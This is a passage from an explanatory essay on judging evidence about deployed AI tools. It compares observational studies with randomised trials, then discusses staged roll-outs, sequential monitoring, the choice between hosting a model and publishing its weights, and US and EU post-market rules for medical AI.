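*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, found weaker agreement across 106 pairs of imitations and trials, nearly all of them about drugs. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 closest imitations. On average, the imitations were neither too favourable nor too unfavourable, but this is only mildly reassuring. If one study makes a drug look 40% better than it is and another makes a different drug look 40% worse, the errors cancel out in the average but still harm patients in both cases.

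Even if each imitation and its trial measured the same effect without bias, chance variation in both would make about five of the 106 pairs differ by a statistically significant amount. In fact, 22 did. Among the 62 closest imitations, 8 differed from their trials, when chance alone would produce about three.

Specific mismatches between study and trial led to some of the failures. Two studies used data on patients who were 99% male to imitate trials that were 66% male, and their results differed significantly from the trials' results. Another study counted deaths after 25 days instead of the trial's 30, and its result was so far from the trial's that dropping this one study noticeably raises the overall correlation.

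### Advertising

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used far more data than LaLonde. It covers 663 experiments on Facebook, each of which randomly divided users into a test group, who could see an advert, and a control group, who couldn't. The median experiment had about 7 million users.

The researchers then looked only at the test groups, where about 77% of people had seen the advert. They compared those people with the rest of the group and adjusted for differences using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the adverts increased an action.

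| Action | Randomised result | Machine learning method | Matching method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors of this size would lead to bad decisions. Suppose a shop makes $20 on each sale and would sell 1,000 items without a campaign. The campaign costs $2,000. A true lift of 5% brings 50 extra sales, so the shop loses $1,000 on the campaign. If it believed the machine learning figure of 24%, it would think the campaign had brought 240 extra sales and a profit of $2,800.

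The methods failed because Facebook doesn't show adverts at random. Each time it has space for an advert, its software runs an auction that favours adverts the user is likely to respond to, and the company doesn't keep all the information behind each decision. Gordon and colleagues therefore see the failure as more of a "data problem" than a fault in the statistical models. The methods did better when a campaign sought new customers instead of people who had already shown an interest, when few people would have bought without the advert, and when more of the test group had not seen it.

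Studies of voluntary AI tool use often resemble the advertising case, because logs rarely record why users chose a tool. A study of a staggered roll-out can be closer to the better drug studies if managers write down how they decided who got the tool first.

### Can anyone tell in advance which studies are right?

Defenders of observational research can fairly say that many of its worst failures were avoidable. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that carefully imitated a trial and matched its result for deaths. When the researchers analysed the same records in a more traditional way, which introduced immortal time bias, the result was in the opposite direction. On this view, a study will usually come close to a trial's result if its users resemble the people in question, follow-up starts at the same point for everyone, and the records capture the outcome reliably.

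Sceptics accept that non-randomised studies are right more often than not, but doubt that anyone can tell beforehand which ones will be wrong. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pools 29 reviews and finds no significant difference on average between observational studies and randomised trials, but it classes the difference as "extreme" in 43.2% of comparisons.

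Wang and colleagues' own results give the sceptics good support. They tested many possible predictors of disagreement, but their final model accounts for only about 10% of the variation. That model includes slow-acting treatments, treatment started in hospital and the balance of men and women. Studies with a registered protocol didn't match their trials any better than the rest. Slow-acting treatments were the clearest warning sign, but researchers may not know how quickly a new treatment works until they have the results.

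The researchers also knew each trial's result, because every imitation came after its trial. People may be more likely to look for mistakes in an analysis when its result differs from the trial's. Hemkens and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, instead looked at observational studies published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, those studies markedly overestimated how much treatments reduced deaths.

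Both sides have a point, but the sceptics' argument matters more to someone who has to rely on a single study. A hospital choosing an AI tool can't average its error with those of a hundred other hospitals. The drug evidence suggests that a study meeting all the conditions for a close match will probably be roughly right. That evidence is much weaker support for a study of an AI tool, because most of the successful comparisons involve prescriptions, which leave clearer records than conversations with a chatbot.

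Companies could test this for their own tools with little extra work. A firm that has already randomised one roll-out could hide the control group from its analysts and ask them to estimate the effect from the other records. The analysts would register their estimate before seeing the randomised result, as OpenAI did with its forecasts of misbehaviour. If their estimates were close for several versions of the same tool, the firm would have a reason to trust their estimate for the next one, but if they were as inaccurate as the methods on Facebook, it should keep randomising.

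### When the trial misses the target

All these comparisons treat the trial result as correct, but a result can be accurate for the trial's participants and still be a poor guide to what a system will do. A common argument is that participants may use an AI system less skilfully than people with a strong reason to master it. For example, the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial may have got less out of the models than a determined person with months to practise would.

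The first Kenyan study offers some evidence that this matters. In its first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, with an interval from 11.1% fewer to 3.0% more. Many clinicians were leaving problems unresolved after a red alert. Penda then made the tool faster, began coaching, and showed clinicians how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%. Some of that increase could be chance, because the intervals for the two periods overlap. Still, if Penda had stopped after a month, it might have concluded that the tool hardly worked.

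The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. Agweyu and colleagues accept that this low uptake may have weakened the effect on patients, but argue that it reflects how clinics would use the tool in practice. Their result is a good guide for a clinic that plans to install the tool and do little else, but a poorer guide to what it could achieve with Penda's earlier coaching.

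The trial may also have understated the effect because some clinicians in its control group had probably used the tool earlier that year. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes even before an alert appeared. If those habits lasted, this carryover would have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

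None of this makes non-randomised evidence more accurate, and anyone who dislikes a disappointing result can misuse the argument by claiming that participants didn't use the tool properly. Comparing only the clinicians who followed the alerts with the control group wouldn't show whether improper use explained the result, because those clinicians may be more careful anyway. Penda could test this explanation by randomly assigning clinicians to work without the tool, with the tool, or with both the tool and coaching.

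## How should a decision to release or withdraw use such evidence?

People deciding on a release usually have several imperfect findings and no time to wait for a better one. They might have a trial of last year's model, some usage logs, a pilot with 200 customers and one alarming incident. Such findings support each other less if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Combining findings with different biases

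Suppose a company wants to know how much an AI tool speeds up its programmers. In its records, programmers who chose to use the tool take 25% less time per task than those who didn't. The most capable programmers probably adopted it first, so this figure is likely too high. The company also runs a trial, but the programmers hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, as some did in METR's second trial. The trial shows a saving of 10%, which is likely too low. If the company is right about the direction of both biases, the true saving is between 10% and 25%, though random error in the two estimates could put it outside that range.

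Now suppose the company has no trial, only records from three offices that show savings of 24%, 25% and 27%. Even though these figures agree, the true saving could be zero if the most capable programmers adopted the tool first in all three offices.

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, call the first approach triangulation, which means combining results from kinds of study whose main biases are different and unrelated. They don't count applying several statistical methods to the same dataset as triangulation, because unrecorded confounders affect all the methods alike, so the methods may agree on a confounded answer.

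The studies also have to address the same question and cover people who have used the tool for similar lengths of time. If the trial covers people's first week and the records cover their second year, practice could explain the difference in their results. A benchmark score and a pilot differ even more. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) distinguishes what a model can do in principle from what happens when people use it in a particular place. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't confirm that a pilot saved anyone time.

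*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) recommends choosing complementary studies in advance. Researchers can then write down which way they expect each bias to run. If they wait until they have seen the results, they can easily think of a reason why a bias ran in a convenient direction.

### Putting the argument in writing

Mukundan and colleagues propose a written argument for relying on an AI system, which they call a Validity Case. It states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for that claim, the assumptions that connect the two, and the use that the argument justifies. They intend it for employers, hospitals and other institutions that act on an AI system's claims about people, but a developer could use the same format for a release decision.

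For Utah's prescription pilot, the claim might be that the AI can safely renew blood-pressure drugs before any physician sees the case. The main evidence is that the first physician agreed with 91% of recommended renewals. To infer the claim from this, we have to assume that seeing the AI's answer didn't sway the physicians, that the AI asked patients the right questions, and that the company won't make the system less cautious. All three assumptions are doubtful. The evidence better supports renewals that a physician checks first.

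An assessor would reach one of four findings:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it before anyone relies on it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions |

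The document also specifies who can suspend the system and which changes, such as a new model or a different group of patients, would require new evidence.

Many panels that write medical treatment guidelines use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and other evidence usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent, if some results probably went unpublished, or if the studies covered different people or treatments from the ones in question. It can raise the rating if the effect is very large, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes might qualify as very large if the panel trusted the human benchmark.

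GRADE has the advantage of long use, but it rates certainty about an effect, and a developer also needs to know what to do about a low rating. A trial of an older model would be rated down because the treatment has changed, and assessors would have to judge by how much. In a Validity Case, the developer would have to explain why the old result should apply to the new model. But the format is still untested. Mukundan and colleagues want researchers to check whether different assessors reach consistent findings, and they warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

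### Can the developer take it back?

Mukundan and colleagues also say that the evidence required should depend on whether errors can be detected and their consequences reversed. For an AI model, this depends largely on how it is released. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can restrict or withdraw it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* mentions that Anthropic temporarily withdrew a model during a dispute with the US government. If a developer publishes a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies.

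Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $10 million a month for two years if it is sound. If it has a hidden flaw, it will do $100 million of net harm a month. Tests put the chance of a flaw at 10%. The expected value of a release is

chance it is sound × total benefit − chance it is flawed × harm before withdrawal

If the developer hosts the model and would notice the flaw and withdraw the model within a month, the expected gain is 0.9 × 240 − 0.1 × 100, or $206 million. If the developer publishes the weights and the harm continues for the full two years, the expected result is 0.9 × 240 − 0.1 × 2,400, a loss of $24 million. The same test results therefore justify hosting the model but not publishing its weights.

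Being able to withdraw a model is worth much less if nobody notices the flaw. In this example, publishing the model is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is below about 9%. Hosting it is worthwhile when that chance is as high as about 71% if the developer notices the flaw within a month, but only up to about 17% if noticing takes a year.

Some harm from a hosted model is also permanent, because withdrawing the model won't bring back a patient who died or retrieve data that an agent leaked. The calculation leaves out some benefits of publishing weights, such as letting outside researchers test a copy that nobody can change without telling them. For a model that could do little damage, those benefits might easily justify publication.

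A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can host the model first and see what goes wrong. Hosting would reveal many ordinary faults, but it would be a poor test of deliberate misuse, because people can remove the safeguards once the weights are published.

Suspending a hosted model is usually easy to reverse. If the concern proves unfounded, users lose a few days of service. A developer can therefore reasonably suspend a model on much weaker evidence than it needed for release, unless people depend on the model for something urgent.

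### Expanding in stages

Developers can limit the harm from a mistake by releasing a system to a small group first. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for Google, suggests shadow trials, pilots and staged roll-outs for health products. It recommends that clinical and development teams set the pass marks for each phase according to the risk, instead of using one universal cut-off.

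Suppose a hospital group wants an AI tool to write discharge summaries, which doctors will check before signing. The group will accept serious errors in at most 0.5% of signed summaries.

1. Before starting, the hospital writes down what counts as a serious error, the 0.5% limit, the version of the tool, the results that would stop the project and who can stop it.
2. The tool writes summaries that nobody uses, and doctors compare them with their own. This reveals obvious faults without putting patients at risk.
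3. A few wards, chosen by lottery, start using the tool. Reviewers check every signed summary against the patient's record, and the waiting wards serve as a comparison group.
4. People who don't work for the developer compare the results with the limit set at the start.
5. If the tool passes, more wards start using it and reviewers check a random sample. If the developer changes the model, the hospital goes back to an earlier step.

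By the 3/n rule, 600 summaries without a serious error would be enough to show that the rate is below 0.5%. But if the hospital requires all 600 to be free of serious errors, a good tool with a true rate of 0.1% would fail 45% of the time. If the hospital instead checks 1,260 summaries and allows up to two errors, the good tool will pass about 87% of the time, and a tool with an error rate of 0.5% will still pass only 5% of the time.

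The hospital has to choose between these rules before it checks any summaries. If it plans to check 600 summaries, finds an error and then switches to the larger sample, it gives a bad tool a second chance to pass.

The limit also helps the hospital decide how far to expand. If the next stage covers 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.5% would mean 50 serious errors. If that is too many, the hospital should choose a smaller next stage or a stricter limit.

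### Checking the results every week

Reviewers will want to see the results as they come in, but each time they check, bad luck alone could push the results past the threshold for an alarm. If they keep checking for long enough, a false alarm becomes practically certain. People who peek at the results of experiments on themselves have the same problem.

A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Suppose 1% of the tool's drafts contain a serious error before doctors correct them, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. In one version of the test, the hospital starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 2 (0.02/0.01) for each draft with a serious error and by about 0.99 (0.98/0.99) for each draft without one. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

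As long as the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

so the score doesn't grow on average. The hospital is like a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't borrow. No more than one such gambler in 20 can ever reach $20, because otherwise gamblers would make money on average from a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the hospital looks.

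This freedom means the hospital needs somewhat more evidence before an alarm is raised. At the usual rate, it would expect 5 errors in 500 drafts. A single test planned for that point would raise an alarm at 10 errors, but the sequential test needs 12. If the error rate has been double the usual rate from the start, the sequential test will take about 800 drafts on average to raise an alarm.

A long good record makes this test slow to detect a new problem. After 5,000 drafts with an error rate of 1%, the score will typically be below one in a million. If an update then doubles the error rate, the test will need about 4,800 more drafts to raise an alarm, instead of 800. The hospital can avoid this delay by restarting the score at each update, although every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

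The hospital can also use a *CUSUM* chart, a method from factory quality control. In one version, the score never falls below 1, so a good record can't delay the alarm. False alarms will eventually happen with this version, and the hospital has to decide how much time should typically pass between them.

### Do medical AI tools get this kind of monitoring?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals' checks on medical AI are mostly manual and sporadic. They cite a review of public approval documents for 692 AI devices registered with the FDA, which found that only 62 (9%) included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Some companies may monitor their devices without describing it in those documents, so the share of tools that get any monitoring is probably higher than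 9%.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether the patients or their illnesses have changed since the tool's release, and whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than an amount fixed beforehand. A change in the patients is a reason to check the tool, but may do no harm. A large drop in performance is a much better reason to restrict the tool.

Suppose a tool was 92% accurate at release and the hospital will tolerate a drop of 3 percentage points. If accuracy falls to 72% for a tenth of the patients and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points, which is too little to trigger an alarm. The hospital could monitor each group separately, but if it ran 40 tests at the 5% level, it would expect two false alarms even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues mention methods that correct for running many tests.

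Their proposal covers tools that predict something, such as whether a patient has a disease, and leaves out language models. Even checking a prediction requires the hospital to find out the right answer, which can be slow and expensive. With a chatbot's advice, there may be no single right answer to check against, so a hospital would first have to decide what to count as an error.

### What US and EU rules require after a product goes on sale

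In the US, medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The agency can order a follow-up study of a particular device, but it doesn't routinely require companies to show that an AI tool remains accurate. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024) describes the same focus on malfunctions and injuries rather than on continuing performance.

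The reports are often poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined the FDA's database of these reports and found a lot of missing data and inaccurate, vague or misleading entries.

A company can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future updates, called a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that an approved device then needs no supplementary application for changes that follow the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on what to include in these plans is not binding. In January 2025, the agency published draft advice on how companies should describe their monitoring, and a February 2026 copy of its agenda still listed the final version as unfinished. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots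 next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Larger changes may follow for devices that use generative AI. A discussion paper from the FDA (August 2026) compares evaluating these devices to training and assessing physicians. Companies would first test a device's knowledge and safety, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the methods for confirming this could range from tests on old patient records, through shadow deployment, to a prospective study.

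Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This could be a good exchange if the monitoring can detect harm quickly, but the present reports are a weak basis for it. The paper sets no requirements yet, and it drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

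The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to follow up a device's clinical performance after it goes on sale, in as much depth as its purpose and risks warrant. Manufacturers must also issue safety notices when they take corrective action. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents. The EU therefore asks for more continuous evidence than the US, though its flexible rules allow very limited studies.

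### How much evidence should come first?

Some researchers want proof of benefit before medical AI spreads widely. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 to registered trials, and only three of those trials had patients' health or daily functioning as the main outcome. They also describe a sepsis warning system in more than half of US hospitals that missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

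The count of three is probably too low, because the researchers found registered trials only through links on the FDA's summary pages. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be about 2% of the devices.

It is less clear that missing evidence leads to worse products. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after approval. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a useless device may never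 be recalled.

Others worry that demands for evidence keep good products from people who need them. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center about drugs designed with AI, suggest that regulators should state which uncertainty each major requirement is meant to resolve, and insist on a randomised trial only where nothing else could resolve it. For example, near copies of existing biological drugs may not need another trial in patients, but an Alzheimer's drug that works in a new way does.

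How much is lost by waiting for a trial depends on how long a system will be in use. Suppose a medical AI tool has a 70% chance of preventing 200 serious complications a year and a 30% chance of causing 200. The table shows the expected number of complications prevented, assuming a one-year trial would correctly show whether the tool prevents or causes them.

| Decision | Tool lasts 2 years | Tool lasts 5 years |
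|---|---|---|
| Release now and never check | 160 | 400 |
| Run the trial, then release only if the tool helps | 140 | 560 |
| Release now and withdraw after 6 months if it harms | 250 | 670 |

Waiting for the trial is slightly worse than releasing the tool unchecked if the tool will be obsolete in two years, but much better if it will last five. Releasing it with monitoring is the best option in both cases, but only if six months of monitoring can show whether the tool causes or prevents complications. Ordinary logs usually can't show this, but a staged release in random order could if the effect and the hospital group are both large enough.

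In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to the separate demand that governments wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI. AI companies control much of the evidence, and tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that help produce evidence.

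This argument is strongest for rules such as reporting duties, which are fairly cheap and easy to repeal. Waiting for proof that Cruise's cars were dangerous, for example, would not have given the IIHS researchers the mileage they lacked. The argument is weaker for a ban or a costly licensing scheme, which could do a lot of harm if the risk turned out to be small.

Somebody could consistently agree with both Abulibdeh and Casper by asking companies for strong evidence that a product helps while letting governments act on weaker evidence that it might do harm. The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of uncertainty, so evidence alone won't settle it, but some findings should change people's minds.

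A useful study would run trials of 50 devices chosen at random from those authorised without outcome trials. If nearly all of them improved patients' health, people who want trials before wide use should relax that demand for similar devices. If half made no difference to patients' health, people who worry about delay should accept that the present rules let through too many useless products. Those who want trials first should also be reassured if staged releases repeatedly revealed harmful tools about as early as trials did.

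Supporters of early regulation should be more willing to wait if companies already published their incidents, usage figures and failed tests, and outside auditors confirmed that the records were complete. Opponents should be more open to early regulation if auditors kept finding serious problems that companies had known about but not disclosed.
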